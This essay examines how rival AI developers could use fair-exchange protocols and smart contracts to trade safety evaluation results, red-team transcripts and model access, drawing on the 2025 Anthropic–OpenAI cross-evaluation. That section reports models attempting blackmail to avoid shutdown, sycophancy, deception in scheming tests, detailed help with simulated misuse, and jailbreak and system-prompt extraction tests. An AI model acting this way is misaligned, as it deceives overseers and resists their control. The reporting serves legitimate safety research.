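# Fair Exchange of Model Access and Evaluation Results Between Rival AI Developers by Smart Contract

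## Why neither rival will hand over its information first

A fair exchange protocol is a fixed series of steps after which either both parties have what the other promised or neither has gained anything. Cryptographers have worked on such protocols since the 1990s, mostly for online sales, where the buyer does not want to pay before receiving the file and the seller does not want to send it before being paid. Companies that build large AI models have much the same problem with safety information. Each tests its models for dangerous behaviour and could learn from its rivals' findings, but whoever shares first has to trust a competitor to share its own. One possible go-between is a smart contract, a program that can hold money and release it by fixed rules. It runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers keep synchronised.

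Take two invented developers, Alpha and Beta, each with an unreleased model. They could trade three kinds of goods:

- An evaluation result is the score or finding from running a stated test on a stated model. Alpha and Beta have each written a misuse test of 500 questions, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. Each runs the other's sealed test on its own unreleased model, and they swap the scores.
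- Audit data are the records behind a finding, such as transcripts, logs and incident reports. Alpha and Beta each offer 1,000 transcripts from red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.
- Model access is the ability to send queries to a model without receiving its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It usually runs through an API, a connection by which one program queries another. Each developer offers 10 million tokens, the word fragments in which the industry measures text.

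Alpha could learn from Beta's score whether its own model is unusually easy to misuse or about average. Beta's transcripts may contain attacks that also work on Alpha's model, and access to Beta's model would let Alpha look for problems that Beta's testers missed. But Alpha would take a risk with everything it sends in return. Beta's sales team could use a bad score against Alpha, a transcript would show what Alpha's unreleased model can do, and access would make it possible for Beta to distill that model, which means training its own model on the outputs of Alpha's. Real developers have been wary even of evaluators who were not competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish because they worried about trade secrets, according to Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*.

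### What going first costs

Suppose, for illustration, that Alpha gains 3 from receiving Beta's goods and loses 1 from exposing its own, and that the same numbers apply to Beta.

| | Beta delivers | Beta withholds |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha delivers | Alpha 2, Beta 2 | Alpha −1, Beta 3 |
| Alpha withholds | Alpha 3, Beta −1 | Alpha 0, Beta 0 |

If Beta delivers, Alpha gets 3 by withholding and only 2 by delivering. If Beta withholds, Alpha gets 0 by withholding and −1 by delivering. Alpha therefore gets 1 more by withholding, whatever Beta does, and the same is true for Beta. So both withhold and get 0, although each would have got 2 if both had delivered.

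This is a prisoner's dilemma, closely related to the "exchange game" in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. In that game, Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one, and each would most like to have both. Unlike Rose, who no longer has her cap once she gives it away, Alpha keeps a copy of everything it sends. Alpha still loses by sending it, because Beta then knows what Alpha knows.

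Taking turns does not help much. Once Alpha has sent its goods, Beta holds something worth 3 and would lose 1 by reciprocating. If Alpha thinks Beta will reciprocate with probability *p*, going first is worth 3*p* − 1 to Alpha, which is positive only when *p* is above one third. More generally, *p* has to exceed the loss from exposure divided by the value of the other side's goods. If Alpha would lose 2 by exposing its red-team transcripts, it needs to be more than two-thirds sure that Beta will reciprocate. The rivals will therefore exclude the most revealing goods first, unless those goods are also worth much more to the other side.

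Rivals may still trade despite this. Beta might deliver its score honestly because it wants the transcripts next. But if both know that model access is the last trade, both expect cheating there because neither has a future deal to protect. That removes the reason to be honest in the transcript trade, and then in the score trade. Actual companies rarely know which deal will be their last, though, and they have reputations, lawyers and courts, which reduce the temptation shown in the table to some degree. OpenAI and Anthropic came close to an agreement to test each other's models, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*.

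A fair exchange would remove the two cells in which only one developer delivers. Both developers would then get 2 or both would get 0, so Alpha would risk nothing by agreeing. This works only if the trade is atomic, meaning that it happens completely or not at all. It also cannot make a bad trade worthwhile. If Alpha would lose 4 through exposure and gain 3 from Beta's goods, it should refuse however good the protocol is.

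### Why information is harder to trade than objects

A developer can't let its rival check a test score before a swap without revealing it, and once the rival has seen the score, a court can't undo the disclosure. Two people swapping bicycles can try them first, and a court can order the return of one that turns out to be stolen.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, pointed out that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until the buyer has it, and by then has acquired it for free. If Alpha lets Beta inspect its score to decide whether it is worth having, Beta has the score. Arrow's buyer can instead rely on the average value of similar information in the past, but this leads to poor decisions. It would especially discourage developers with the most valuable information from taking part. If their transcripts contained a new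 and serious attack, Beta would still value the transcripts like any other batch of 1,000.

Barter makes this worse. In an ordinary sale, only the buyer has to guess at the value of what they are getting, because the seller can easily check the payment. The survey *Fair Exchange*, by Pagnia, Vogt and Gärtner, gives digital money and digital signatures as examples of items that are simple to validate, and a software package that promises "high performance" as an example of one that is not. Alpha and Beta are each buying, and paying with, something that is hard to validate, so both have to guess.

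Pagnia and colleagues also note that a provider has no effective way to stop a recipient from keeping a private copy of a digital good it returns. Model access is a partial exception. They compare rights like this to an airline ticket, which a third party can cancel until the passenger has taken the flight. If Beta stops answering Alpha's queries after 4 million tokens, Alpha can cut off Beta's unused access but cannot recover the answers Beta has already stored.

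Pagnia and colleagues explain that even if both parties press "send" at the same moment, delivery takes time and either can break it off partway. Beta could stop at transcript 400 just as Alpha's last one arrives. On a network with no upper limit on delays, Alpha cannot tell whether Beta is slow or has quit. Timing also matters because a score on an unreleased model loses much of its value on release day. The survey's term for such goods is "time-sensitive". Disputes over them are hard to settle because the recipient can say that the item came too late to be useful, and no third party can tell whether that is true.

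### What "fair" covers

Pagnia and colleagues use a definition of fair exchange in which each party starts with an item and a description of the item it wants in return. The protocol must meet three requirements. First, each party must receive the other's item if both follow the protocol, neither backs out, and both items match their descriptions. Second, a party that follows the protocol must always reach a definite end, either success or cancellation. Third, if a party cheats or an item does not match its description, no honest party may gain or lose anything valuable.

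When the asset is information, "anything valuable" must be defined carefully. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* (2025) uses a stricter definition, under which if an honest party fails to get the other party's asset, the other party must not have learned any non-trivial information about the honest party's asset. Suppose a cancelled trade reveals that Alpha's model gave harmful help on more than 100 of the 500 questions. Beta would then have most of what it wanted, even without the score itself.

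Pagnia and colleagues also distinguish strong from weak fairness. Under strong fairness, the system itself guarantees the outcome. Under weak fairness, the honest party gets proof that it followed the protocol, which it can take to a court or some other arbiter. They rank financial compensation below getting the item, because compensation is not what the parties set out to trade for. The difference matters a great deal to Alpha, which could win its case and collect damages while Beta still knew the score.

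Even strong fairness is less than Alpha wants. It has three separate demands, and people tend to run them together.

The demand for delivery is that both sides deliver or neither does. This is the part that fair-exchange protocols handle best.

Genuineness means that the goods are what Beta said they were. The definition mentions matching a description, but somebody has to write that description and somebody has to be able to check it. Pagnia and colleagues assume that an accurate enough description exists, though they concede that writing a complete one is often impossible. In their example, two strangers agree to swap digital identity cards. One of them might send a weather forecast instead, which a third party would catch at once, or someone else's valid card, which is much harder to catch. Beta could similarly send a real score from an older and tamer model. *Mechanisms to Verify International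 Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates self-reported evaluations as giving very little confidence on their own. Karapapas, Pittaras and colleagues stress in *Towards Probabilistic Semantic Assurance in Decentralized Data Exchange* that a dataset can also arrive complete and on time and still be irrelevant, corrupted or mislabelled. For example, Beta could send 1,000 authentic transcripts that contain nothing of interest.

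The demand about later use is that Beta not train on Alpha's goods, leak them or show them to Alpha's customers. The definition of fair exchange does not cover this, because its requirements apply only while the protocol is running, and later use happens after it ends. Law can help, but Arrow thought that legal property rights could only ever be a partial barrier, because it is hard to say where one item of information stops and a similar one begins.

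### The parts of the mechanism

Most designs use the same few tools, and the Alpha and Beta trade has a use for each of them.

A hash is a short string computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes. Alpha computes the hash of its 1,000 transcripts and gives it to Beta before the trade. When the transcripts arrive, Beta computes the hash again. If Alpha has removed an embarrassing transcript in the meantime, the two hashes will differ.

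A commitment is a published value that fixes a file or number without revealing it. Suppose Alpha's model gave harmful help on 37 of the 500 questions. Publishing a hash of "37" alone would reveal the score, because Beta could quickly hash all 501 possible scores and find the match. So Alpha joins 37 to a long random number and publishes the hash of the two together. Later it reveals both, and Beta checks that they produce the same hash. This prevents Alpha from changing its score to 12 after seeing that Beta scored 15, but it doesn't show that 37 was the true score.

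Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Alpha can send Beta the scrambled transcripts days ahead, and Beta can do the same. They then have to exchange only two short keys instead of two large files. Neither company can stop partway through, at transcript 400, but one of them still has to send its key first.

Alpha and Beta can avoid this problem with escrow. Each gives its key to a third party they both trust, who passes the keys on only when both have arrived. In the simplest protocol that Pagnia and colleagues describe, the third party receives the items themselves, checks each against what the other side asked for, and forwards them if both checks succeed. If the transcripts are encrypted, the third party needs to hold only the keys, but without the transcripts it cannot check their contents.

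A smart contract can do part of the escrow agent's job. In a sale, the buyer locks money in the contract and the seller publishes the key. The contract then compares the key with the seller's earlier commitment and releases the money if they match. Cryptographers have proved that fair exchange requires either a third party or further assumptions. A contract serves as the third party in many designs, including *DEXO* (2025), a protocol for data markets.

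A smart contract can hold Alpha's and Beta's money but not their secrets, because what it stores is normally public. *Decentralized Fair Exchange with Advertising* treats the blockchain as the arbiter on the condition that both assets are blockchain-based, as coins are, but a red-team transcript is not. If Alpha publishes its key first, the contract cannot make Beta publish too. It can only take the deposit that Beta locked in beforehand and loses if it cheats or quits, so Alpha again gets only compensation. Publishing a key also lets anyone with the scrambled file read it, a leak that Karapapas and colleagues acknowledge in their own design.

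### What already exists

Researchers have published many protocols for selling files and datasets. The best known is probably *FairSwap* (Dziembowski et al., 2018), which keeps the file off the Ethereum blockchain because storing a single megabyte there would have cost more than $500 in fees at the time. The contract holds only the money and some short fingerprints, and it intervenes when the buyer can prove that a specific part of the delivery was wrong. A sale cost about $1.73. Karapapas and colleagues add a sampling step for datasets, in which the buyer opens a random selection of pieces before approving the payment, but they have yet to build the whole system. These protocols exchange data for money, whereas Alpha and Beta want to exchange data with each other.

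As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of leading AI developers using a smart contract to exchange results, audit data or access. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes current AI audits as relying on contracts or manual processes. The closest precedent is a pilot that Google announced in August 2026, which dealt with a similar standoff between a developer and outside testers. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that until then, either the testers handed over their questions or the developer handed over its weights. In the pilot, outside organisations ran private test questions on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite inside an enclave, a hardware-protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to read. The pilot did not involve a rival developer or a smart contract. Its technical report, *Double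 Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), says that computing cost is no longer the main bottleneck for tests of this kind, and that the delays come from getting people to agree on the legal terms and review each other's code.

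## What rival developers have exchanged under ordinary agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic have already traded safety information without escrow, deposits or a smart contract. They used ordinary API connections and relied on terms of service and each other's reputation. A fair-exchange mechanism is worth building only if it improves on this. Judging from past deals, the risk of one side failing to deliver does not seem to be the main obstacle to sharing. The companies have argued more about what a rival may do with its access, and they have limited exchanges to models already on sale.

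### The joint evaluation of 2025

In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models. OpenAI (2025) described this as the first major exercise of its kind between AI labs. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* summarizes Anthropic's report on its side of the exercise.

| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
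|---|---|---|
| Models tested | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Main subjects | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination, scheming | Help with misuse, sycophancy, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Existing internal tests with few changes | Long automated conversations and hand-built scenarios |
| Known distortion | Some prompts first written to break OpenAI's own models | Some techniques unavailable or awkward through OpenAI's API |

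OpenAI accessed the Claude models through a public API. Both companies relaxed some safeguards outside the models because they would have interfered with the tests. For instance, a filter that blocks questions about explosives would hide how the model itself answers them.

In 2025 each company questioned its rival's model directly and saw the answers, so it only had to assume that the API was serving the model it named. When Alpha and Beta trade scores, however, Alpha runs Beta's test on its own model and reports the score, so Beta needs a reason to believe it.

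In one test, OpenAI hid a password in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message, and repeatedly tried to extract it. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models did less well than o3 and o4-mini against jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's trained refusals, though in one jailbreak scenario they were about level with o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automatic grader. On tests of hallucination, where a model invents facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time, while o3 and o4-mini declined less often and invented more. In the scheming tests, o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates of deceptive behaviour overall. Opus 4 did worse with step-by-step reasoning switched on than off.

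Anthropic used Claude-based agents to generate thousands of simulated conversations. A separate automated investigator examined each model 50 times, for about 100 turns each. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were much more willing than o3 or the Claude models to cooperate with simulated misuse, and gave detailed help with requests about drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. All the models showed some sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), and in some cases endorsed a simulated user's delusions. All of them would also attempt blackmail to keep themselves running if a scenario gave them a strong enough motive and a clear opportunity. Anthropic rated o3 as better aligned than its own Opus 4 on most of what it measured.

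The two sets of results were hard to compare, partly because access was less equal than it looked. Some of Anthropic's tests rely on prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. OpenAI's API did not offer this to outsiders. Most of Anthropic's tests used a text format that went against recommended practice for OpenAI's API, which may have disadvantaged o3 and o4-mini. Anthropic also relied heavily on Claude to summarise and score the results, which could have introduced bias.

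OpenAI's tests had a different problem. In one of them, OpenAI gave Claude prompts that human testers had already found to work against particular models. The Claude models did better than o3, which OpenAI said it expected because the prompts targeted its own models. OpenAI also dropped some tests because the two companies structure their models' instructions differently.

A contract that promised Alpha and Beta "10 million tokens each" would not account for differences in what their APIs allow. If Alpha's API allows prefilling and Beta's does not, Alpha can run fewer kinds of test on Beta's model than Beta can run on Alpha's with the same number of tokens.

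OpenAI got more than scores from the exercise. It could read some of Claude's written reasoning, and it reprinted parts. In one example, Opus 4 recognised that a user was trying to trick it into revealing a password, worked out that it should return nothing, and then included the password in its answer. In a score this would be one more failure, but the transcript suggests more specifically that the model can understand an attack and still not act on that understanding. This is a decent argument for trading audit data as well as results.

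OpenAI found Anthropic's unusual scenarios useful, including those on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", but much of what it learned confirmed priorities it already had. Some of the information was also slightly out of date, because the reports came out on 27 August and covered models that ChatGPT had used before OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August.

### Why neither company needed protection

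Any paying customer could already query these models, so the extra exposure came from the relaxed safeguards and a skilled rival's close scrutiny. In the earlier payoff example, exposure lowered Alpha's payoff by 1, and Alpha had to be more than one-third sure that Beta would reciprocate. If exposure lowers the payoff by only 0.1, Alpha needs to be just over 3% sure, so it can go first.

Publication was also easier than it might look. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported that the companies published simultaneously. Neither company backed out, although both had an excuse and an opportunity to do so after Anthropic cut off OpenAI's commercial access to Claude on 1 August, between the testing period and the reports.

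But the 2025 exercise is weaker evidence of trust than it seems, because OpenAI reported mainly on Claude and Anthropic mainly on OpenAI's models. A company that withheld its report would mostly have spared its rival embarrassment. Alpha and Beta each have to reveal their own bad score in the hope of seeing the other's. This gives them a much stronger incentive to cheat, and the 2025 exercise did not test that incentive.

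When OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models in 2025, the main temptation was to publish an unfair report. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, the companies believed evaluations like these would help businesses choose between models, so each report could affect sales. Both companies seem to have resisted the temptation. Anthropic put o3 ahead of Opus 4, and OpenAI ranked Claude first at handling conflicts between system and user instructions while warning against sweeping conclusions. Fair exchange would do little about this temptation, because a company can deliver a slanted report on time.

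### When Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access

The August 2025 cut-off is the clearest public case of access between these rivals going wrong. *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025) reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API after finding that OpenAI engineers were using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, ahead of the launch of GPT-5. An Anthropic spokesperson called this use "a direct violation of our terms of service". Those terms prohibit reverse engineering and using Claude to develop competing products, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

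OpenAI replied that it had been doing industry-standard benchmarking and safety work. AlternativeTo's *Anthropic abruptly revokes OpenAI’s access to Claude API* noted that OpenAI also considered the decision one-sided, because Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic promised to keep allowing access "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations".

The promise is hard to apply because the topic of a test doesn't always show its purpose. OpenAI's comparisons reportedly covered coding and creative writing, which look like product research, as well as self-harm, defamation and child sexual abuse material, which look like safety work. But OpenAI could ask Claude 200 questions about self-harm to find out whether Claude is safe, to get a standard for GPT-5 to match, or both, and Anthropic would see the same questions in its logs in each case.

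OpenAI lost its general access while Anthropic kept its own, but this does not appear to have been one-sided delivery. Anthropic's stated complaint was about how OpenAI used its access, and it did not accuse OpenAI of withholding anything.

If the two companies had linked their access, so that either one would lose its own by cutting off the other, Anthropic would have had a reason to hesitate whether or not OpenAI was breaking the rules. But a developer that catches its rival distilling its model should be able to stop it at once without penalty. Linked access therefore needs an exception for misuse, and somebody has to decide what counts as misuse, which OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed about.

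### The draft agreement of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic later came close to a more formal agreement, The Information reported in September 2026. Wallstreetcn's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a short Chinese summary of that reporting, gives the terms. Earlier that year, the companies and their lawyers discussed a legally binding agreement to test each other's models for vulnerabilities and potential dangers. Each company would have received API access to the other's commercial models, but not to unreleased ones, and would have guaranteed not to retain the other's data during testing.

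A ban on retaining data addresses the worry about later use, but it could hinder testing. Suppose Anthropic finds that an OpenAI model gives working instructions for a cyberattack. If the model's answers count as OpenAI's data, Anthropic may have to delete the transcript that proves the finding. OpenAI would then have to reproduce the problem itself or trust a competitor's report. If Anthropic may keep some transcripts as evidence, the contract has to specify which ones and for how long. The ban is also hard to verify, because OpenAI's logs would record its model's answers but not whether Anthropic had kept a copy.

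The companies never completed the deal. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, cites coverage that described it as "abandoned for unknown reasons" after it had reached the contracting stage. The reported terms limit what each company exposes and what its rival may keep. None concerns who delivers first, so they give no reason to think fair exchange could have saved the deal. The lawyers may not have cared about the order, because if both companies open their APIs on a Monday and one closes its API on Tuesday, the other can do the same and has lost only a day.

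The exclusion of unreleased models is probably the most important term for anyone designing a new mechanism. It leaves out the period when a warning would be most useful, because the developer can still fix or delay the model. It also leaves out the access that Alpha and Beta want to trade. A fair-exchange protocol might make developers more willing to include unreleased models by assuring each that it will not be the only one exposed. That would help if the worry was unequal exposure, but it might not change the lawyers' minds if they objected to a competitor having any access to an unreleased model.

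### Sharing warnings through an industry body

AI companies voluntarily share information about vulnerabilities and threats through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as participants. Elon Musk's xAI is not a member. The members do not share unreleased models with one another.

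When sharing is voluntary, a member could read everyone else's warnings for a year and contribute none. This matters less than the prisoner's dilemma would suggest, because members lose little by sharing some warnings. Suppose Alpha discovers that a criminal group is using chatbots to write convincing bank emails. Telling Beta reveals little about Alpha's model, and if a scandal at Beta would also damage Alpha's reputation, Alpha may be better off sending the warning even if it never gets one back. In that case there is no dilemma for a smart contract to solve, and using one would only delay the warning.

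Voluntary sharing works less well for warnings that reveal something about the sender. A report that Alpha's unreleased model can talk its way past a company's security staff would be valuable to Beta, but it would also reveal how capable the model is. Under a voluntary arrangement, Alpha can withhold that report and remain a member in good standing. The same problem applies to Alpha's 1,000 red-team transcripts. A conditional exchange is more useful here because Alpha might release such material if it knew it would receive something comparable.

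### Musk's proposal for review before release

In an interview with *The Economist* published in July 2026, Musk suggested that the leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and security, and that competitors get a week or two of early access to review new models. The government would step in only if a company flagged a security problem that was not being fixed. "Competitors can keep each other honest," he said, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported. Musk made a similar suggestion at the All-In Summit, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan.

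This is the one proposal in which going first would be a serious problem. Developers don't finish their models on the same day. Suppose Alpha finishes a model in March and gives Beta two weeks with it, and Beta's next model is due in June. By then Beta has learned what it wanted from Alpha's model, and it can claim that a launch deadline leaves no time for Alpha to review the new one.

Escrow doesn't solve this, because in March there is no finished Beta model to put into it. Beta could lock up a deposit that it loses if it refuses access in June, but Alpha would then have only a promise backed by money, which is weaker than an atomic trade. The companies could also wait until both have a model ready. That may be practical, since OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had all released new models in the month before Musk's interview came out. But a developer that is ready to launch would have to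 hold its model back for its slower rival, and it could easily lose more from the delay than it gains from the review.

A rival also has a commercial reason to find problems that delay a launch, and knowing about those problems can expose the developer to legal liability. Musk said that the liability "would be enormous" for a company that shipped a model after a rival had raised a red flag. A developer might therefore turn down even a fair exchange because it does not want the rival's findings on file. Musk also acknowledged that he and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, would have to set aside a personal feud, which a protocol cannot make them do.

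### The talks of September 2026 and what followed

OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said on 15 September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. He said it was "better to try to work together to prioritize safety" (Claims Journal, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*, 2026). The three companies were also discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report cited in Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). The idea came from a July essay in which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led organisation similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

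A standards body would avoid much of the exchange problem, because Alpha and Beta would each submit a model to it and neither would need to see the other's. But they would learn less from each other. If the body told Beta only that Alpha's model had passed, Beta would not see the attacks and failures in Alpha's transcripts, which were the reason to trade.

The dispute around these talks was about competition law. Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver, but by 20 September four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI over an alleged agreement to slow AI, as Stan reported in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026).

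Since then, the companies' public commitments have relied more on outsiders than on rivals. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, signed a White House accord of voluntary safety commitments on 29 September. In December, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Hiring auditors replaces the worry about a competitor with the worry about publication that *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) had already reported. An auditor has no model to offer in return, so there is no exchange to make fair, and the negotiation is about who can read the findings.

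Anthropic and OpenAI are still directly sharing data on how fast their models are improving, according to Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026), but they disagree on how to measure it. That disagreement could spoil a trade even if both sides deliver what they promised. For example, if Alpha reports how long a task its model can complete and Beta reports scores on a fixed set of exams, they can swap the figures honestly and simultaneously and still not know whose model is improving faster.

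## Deciding what to trade and writing the conditions

Alpha and Beta can avoid swapping figures that nobody can compare if they settle in advance what each will deliver and how a program will check it. Each developer writes a condition, a test that the other's goods must pass. Call Alpha's goods *a* and Beta's goods *b*. Alpha's condition *F* equals 1 if Beta's goods pass and 0 if they fail. Beta's condition *G* does the same for Alpha's goods. The contract then follows one rule:

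> Trade if and only if *F*(*b*) = 1 and *G*(*a*) = 1.

If either value is 0, the contract cancels the trade. Both developers have to finalize their conditions before the goods go in, because if Beta could rewrite a condition at the last minute, it could cancel the trade at will.

### Which conditions a program can check

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) contrasts a diamond's weight, which anyone can check on a scale, with a doctor's claim to be the world's best at treating ulcers, which is hard to check because nobody has specified what "best" means.

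"A serious effort" and "a relevant finding" are like the doctor's claim. Alpha can only replace them with something countable, and Beta may be able to reach the required count without doing what Alpha wanted.

| What Alpha wants | What a program can check | How Beta could pass anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The agreed test | The question file has the agreed hash | No easy way |
| Delivery on time | The goods arrive by noon on 1 March | No easy way |
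| A score no better than Alpha's | The score lies in a stated range | Test a different model |
| Serious red-teaming | 1,000 transcripts of at least ten turns each | Send long, aimless conversations |
| Relevant findings | A named grading program marks 50 transcripts as successful attacks | Send 50 versions of one old attack |

Grossman offered a partial solution for when quality is hard to describe. A carmaker can't easily prove that a car is well built, but it can guarantee the car against breakdowns, which are easy to observe and happen more often to bad cars. Beta could similarly agree to pay Alpha if, within 90 days of the model's release, outsiders publish a serious attack of a type that Beta's transcripts should have covered. But Alpha wants information now, not money months later, and Beta would sometimes have to pay even though its testers had worked honestly and missed the attack.

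### Alpha's and Beta's conditions

For the score trade, Alpha might accept Beta's result if all of these hold:

- Beta ran the 500 misuse questions whose hash Alpha published on 1 February.
- A single model, identified by the hash of its weights, answered those questions and 200 sealed capability questions, in mixed order and with the same settings.
- The model answered at least 140 of the capability questions correctly.
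- The result and the proof of how Beta produced it arrive by noon on 1 March.

Beta's conditions would mirror these, with its own test and its own capability threshold.

Alpha includes the capability questions because it wants the test run on Beta's strongest model. No program can check that directly, since it would have to examine every model Beta owns, including any that Beta hasn't mentioned. But if Beta's best public model gets 120 of the 200 questions right, a model that gets 140 is clearly more capable. Because the same weights answer the misuse questions, Beta can't submit an older, less dangerous model for that part. Mixing the capability and misuse questions makes it harder for Beta to switch on extra filters when the misuse part begins. Alpha also has to keep the capability questions sealed, or Beta could train a weaker model to answer them.

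This is a decent but incomplete substitute. If Beta has another model that would score 170, it can still submit the one that scores 140. Alpha could ask for the exact capability score and compare it with whatever Beta releases a month later, which would at least expose the trick afterwards. But the exact capability of an unreleased model is among the things Beta least wants a rival to know, so Beta will probably agree to reveal only whether the model passed. Alpha then has to choose the threshold carefully, because an honest trade fails if Alpha asks for 160 and Beta's strongest model scores 150.

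Beta may also want a condition on the misuse score. Its model gave harmful help on 15 of the 500 questions, and it would rather not show this to a rival with a cleaner record. So it might demand that Alpha's count be at least 15, but a failed trade would then reveal much more.

### What a refused trade gives away

A cancelled trade reveals information. The acceptance rule is a logical AND, which *McFIL* (Zinkus, Cao and Green, 2023) uses as its simplest example of how a perfectly secure computation can leak. If one party enters a 1, the output equals the other party's secret input. Beta can enter a 1 by offering goods that it knows will meet Alpha's condition. If the trade still fails, Beta learns that Alpha's goods failed Beta's condition. Better encryption doesn't help, because Beta learns this from the correct output.

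If Beta's condition covers only hashes and dates, Beta learns that Alpha was late or ran the wrong file. If it includes a minimum score, Beta learns that Alpha's score is below the minimum, and it can try again with a different minimum. Alpha's 37 harmful answers out of 500 come to 7 on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose Beta tests whether the score is at least 50, then 25, 12, 6, 9, 7 and 8. The answers are no, no, no, yes, no, yes and no, and only a score of 7 fits them all. Each answer roughly halves the possible scores, and seven yes-or-no answers can distinguish 128 scores, so seven attempts are enough to find any of the 101 scores on the scale. Nine attempts would give the exact count out of 500.

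Zinkus and colleagues built a tool that finds such sequences automatically. Given only a description of a program that compares two people's salaries, it rediscovered this halving search. They mention a smart contract that a party can run repeatedly as one place where such an attack may be possible.

However, a "yes" completes the trade, so Beta has to hand over its own score. Beta can avoid this if the contract reports the two conditions separately. It can submit a file with the wrong hash, which is sure to fail Alpha's condition, and read only the answer about Alpha. The contract should therefore publish a single joint result. Beta would then learn nothing by submitting a bad file, and with a good one its search would end at the first "yes". But Beta could still learn a lot by stopping after three refusals, when it would know that Alpha's score is below 12.

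The most direct remedy is to limit the number of attempts. With two answers, Beta can sort the 101 scores into at most four groups, so it would typically still have about 25 candidates. But honest mistakes also use up attempts, so if one of Alpha's engineers uploads the wrong file, the companies may have to wait months for another try. The limit also only works if Alpha can tell who is behind each attempt, because Beta could ask a friendly company to make more on its behalf.

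Fees are a weaker deterrent. At $50,000 per failed attempt, seven failures would cost Beta $350,000, which a large AI developer would hardly notice. A fee high enough to stop Beta would also put off honest traders. And if the fee goes to Alpha, Alpha profits from making trades fail.

A fixed menu of thresholds protects better against repeated attempts. Before testing, the developers agree on a few bands, such as below 5%, 5% to 20%, and above 20%, and allow thresholds only at the edges. Beta could then try a hundred times and learn only which band Alpha's score is in. However, Beta could no longer require a score at least as bad as its own 3%, which was the condition it wanted.

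The developers could also use cryptography or an enclave to compute the joint result without showing either side the other's condition. This prevents Alpha from reading that Beta demands at least 15 harmful answers and guessing that Beta's own count is about 15. But Beta still learns the result, so it can still search for Alpha's score by changing its threshold. Hiding the conditions may even make this search easier, because Alpha can no longer see the threshold change.

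For a first trade, Alpha and Beta should probably leave the misuse score out of the conditions and agree to swap whatever scores the tests produce. Beta would lose its protection against being the only one with an embarrassing result, but it could no longer infer anything about Alpha's score from a failed hash or a missed deadline.

Information can leak even earlier, while the developers are still discussing what to trade. Winsborough and Li's *Safety in Automated Trust Negotiation* describes Bob, who has an official certificate of low income and shows it only to registered non-profits. When a property company called SwampLand asks for the certificate, Bob's software replies with his terms for showing it. The same request to Alice, who has no certificate, fails. SwampLand can therefore tell that Bob has a low income without seeing the certificate. Similarly, if Beta asks for reports of models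 breaking out of a test environment and Alpha replies with its terms, Beta can conclude that there have been such incidents.

Winsborough and Li's remedy is for everyone to state the same terms for an item whether or not they hold it. This works only if people with nothing to hide do it too, so they suggest that whoever defines a category of sensitive information should also publish standard terms for it. An industry body could do this for incident reports, but developers would then sometimes spend weeks negotiating over reports that don't exist.

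### How much each side should give

Alpha and Beta each offer 1,000 transcripts, but real developers would rarely have the same number. In *Fair Data-Exchange Mechanisms*, Hakim, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis (2026) propose that each side send as many items as the smaller collection contains. If Alpha has 60 transcripts and Beta has 100, each sends 60, leaving Alpha with 120 and Beta with 160. Full sharing would give both 160, and copying Beta's remaining 40 would cost nothing.

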